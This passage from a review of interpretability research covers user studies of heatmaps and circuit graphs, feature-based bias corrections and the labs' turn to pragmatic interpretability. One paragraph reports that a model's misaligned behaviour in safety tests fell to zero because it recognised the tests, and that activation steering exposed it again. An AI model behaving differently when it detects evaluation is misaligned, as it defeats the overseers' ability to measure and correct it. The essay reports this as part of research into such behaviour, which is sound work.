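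The review set no minimum sample size or quality standard, so some of the null results may come from studies too small to detect a modest benefit. It also excluded studies of text. Despite these limits, its results make it hard to assume that a heatmap will help people just because it looks informative.

### What people have been asked about graphs

Studies that tested circuits with participants have measured different things. In Kwon and colleagues' study, 33 people rated how relevant and appropriate the circuits seemed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, asked 16 people from outside the field to rate how interpretable individual units of an image model were, without telling them which were neurons and which were learned features. The participants rated the learned features as more interpretable in every layer.

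Those 16 people judged individual units, so their ratings are evidence about a graph's nodes but not its edges. *ADAG* tested predictions made by a language model, not by people. None of these tests measured whether people predict a network's output better with a causal graph than without one.

Researchers could test graphs by adapting the design that Colin and colleagues used for heatmaps. Participants would study graphs for several prompts, then predict the model's answers to new prompts without seeing a graph. One comparison group would see only the prompts and answers, another would see heatmaps, and a third would see graphs with the edges shuffled. If people did as well with shuffled edges as with real ones, any benefit from the graphs would come from the labels rather than the edges. The main obstacle is time. Participants in the heatmap trial needed five to eight minutes for the whole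 experiment, while a trained reader needs one to two hours to understand a single attribution graph.

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of graph and also presents no evidence about users. Its method cuts an image into patches and looks for visual patterns that recur in an existing network's activations. Each pattern becomes a node, and the researchers train a new classifier on these nodes. For a photograph of a skin growth, the explanation lists the most important patterns, with the location and importance score of each.

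Hossain and colleagues list classification performance, control over how many patterns the classifier uses, and deletion and insertion tests of the importance scores among their contributions, but not a trial with doctors or other users. One of their best results is an AUC of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) with only two of ten patterns active on average. However, that dataset has only 200 images, and about 30 of them (15 per cent) were for testing. The graph connects every pattern to every other, and people add names such as "lesion-boundary-like" afterwards. It may well be easier to read than a heatmap, but it explains the new classifier and not the neurons of the original network.

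### Corrections by experts

There is better evidence that experts can use circuits to correct a model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. The researchers identified the learned features that most influenced the classifier, read the text that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed to be about gender instead of the job.

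The classifier then did much better on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated. Retraining it with the same features switched off improved it further. This required no balanced training data, which may not exist for a real shortcut.

Switching off neurons worked less well than switching off learned features, even though Marks and colleagues used balanced data to help choose the neurons. But this comparison predates RelP and the other changes that made neurons competitive with learned features on subject-verb agreement, so it may understate how well switching off neurons can work.

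Kim, Kim and colleagues report that simple manual edits made ImageNet classifiers rely less on spurious correlations. They built circuits from learned features in the residual stream of three vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. On a standard vision transformer, feature circuits of different sizes had an average faithfulness of 94.1 per cent, against 61.4 per cent for neuron circuits. The "neurons" here appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. If so, this comparison and the 16 participants' ratings provide little evidence about neurons inside the MLPs.

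To keep the circuits small, the method averages each feature over all the patches. A person can see from the circuit that a feature for, say, green contributed to the answer "Granny Smith", but not which part of the picture it came from, which a heatmap would show.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the editor understood the model. To correct the gender shortcut, someone had to look at features one at a time and decide whether each was about gender, which relies on the node labels and hardly at all on the edges between them. The researchers had also created the shortcut themselves, which puts them in a similar position to the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues had warned. An edit may need no understanding at all. Ahmad and colleagues repaired image classifiers by silencing harmful units that a statistical test had picked.

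To test the graph more fairly, researchers could give several editors the same faulty model without telling them what the fault is. Some editors would get a graph, some a list of the same labelled units without the connections, and some only heatmaps. Researchers could then score the edits on new data, including data on which an edit might make the model perform worse.

### What the laboratories chose to work on

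Two of the main laboratories in the field have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind would focus on problems where it could measure whether interpretability helped. They had been disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including their own, and they list self-repair and the persistent errors of learned features among the obstacles.

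The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a correction made without any graph. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. According to the paper, learned features did no better than this simple steering vector, despite the effort the field had put into them.

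In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that learned features are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about what a model is doing, but that simpler methods are better at detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind. If this also applies to graphs made of learned features, the graphs would be most useful for finding unknown shortcuts, the task on which heatmap users did poorly. Marks and colleagues tested an easier task, because they already knew which shortcut they were looking for.

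Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of models' mechanisms, and now prefers research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that the team needs to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text than with complete accounts of its mechanisms, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

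These decisions reflect the judgement of people who know the methods well, but they are weak evidence of how useful a graph is to its reader. Both teams also had to consider how soon the work would produce useful results. People investigating an incident often need to know what led a model to a particular decision, and attribution graphs address that kind of question.

Others think the retreat is premature. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that circuits are becoming much simpler. The circuit Wang and colleagues found in 2022 had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. But these circuits come from small models that the team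 trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao expects the technique could be extended to existing models, but this is a guess.

Gao argues for full understanding on the grounds that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change. For example, a steering vector that works on Sonnet 4.5 might fail on a later model. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests. One reader replied that nobody can keep all the details of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. Self-repair makes even approximate answers hard to trust.

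Cammarata is more optimistic about large models, and reports finding mostly understandable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata wants to study their neurons and circuits directly, with experiments on a scale that only AI agents could manage. If agents read most of the graphs, people's difficulty with graphs of hundreds of nodes would matter less. But people would depend on the agents' summaries, which would need the same kind of trial as heatmaps have had, with a comparison group and predictions that can turn out wrong.
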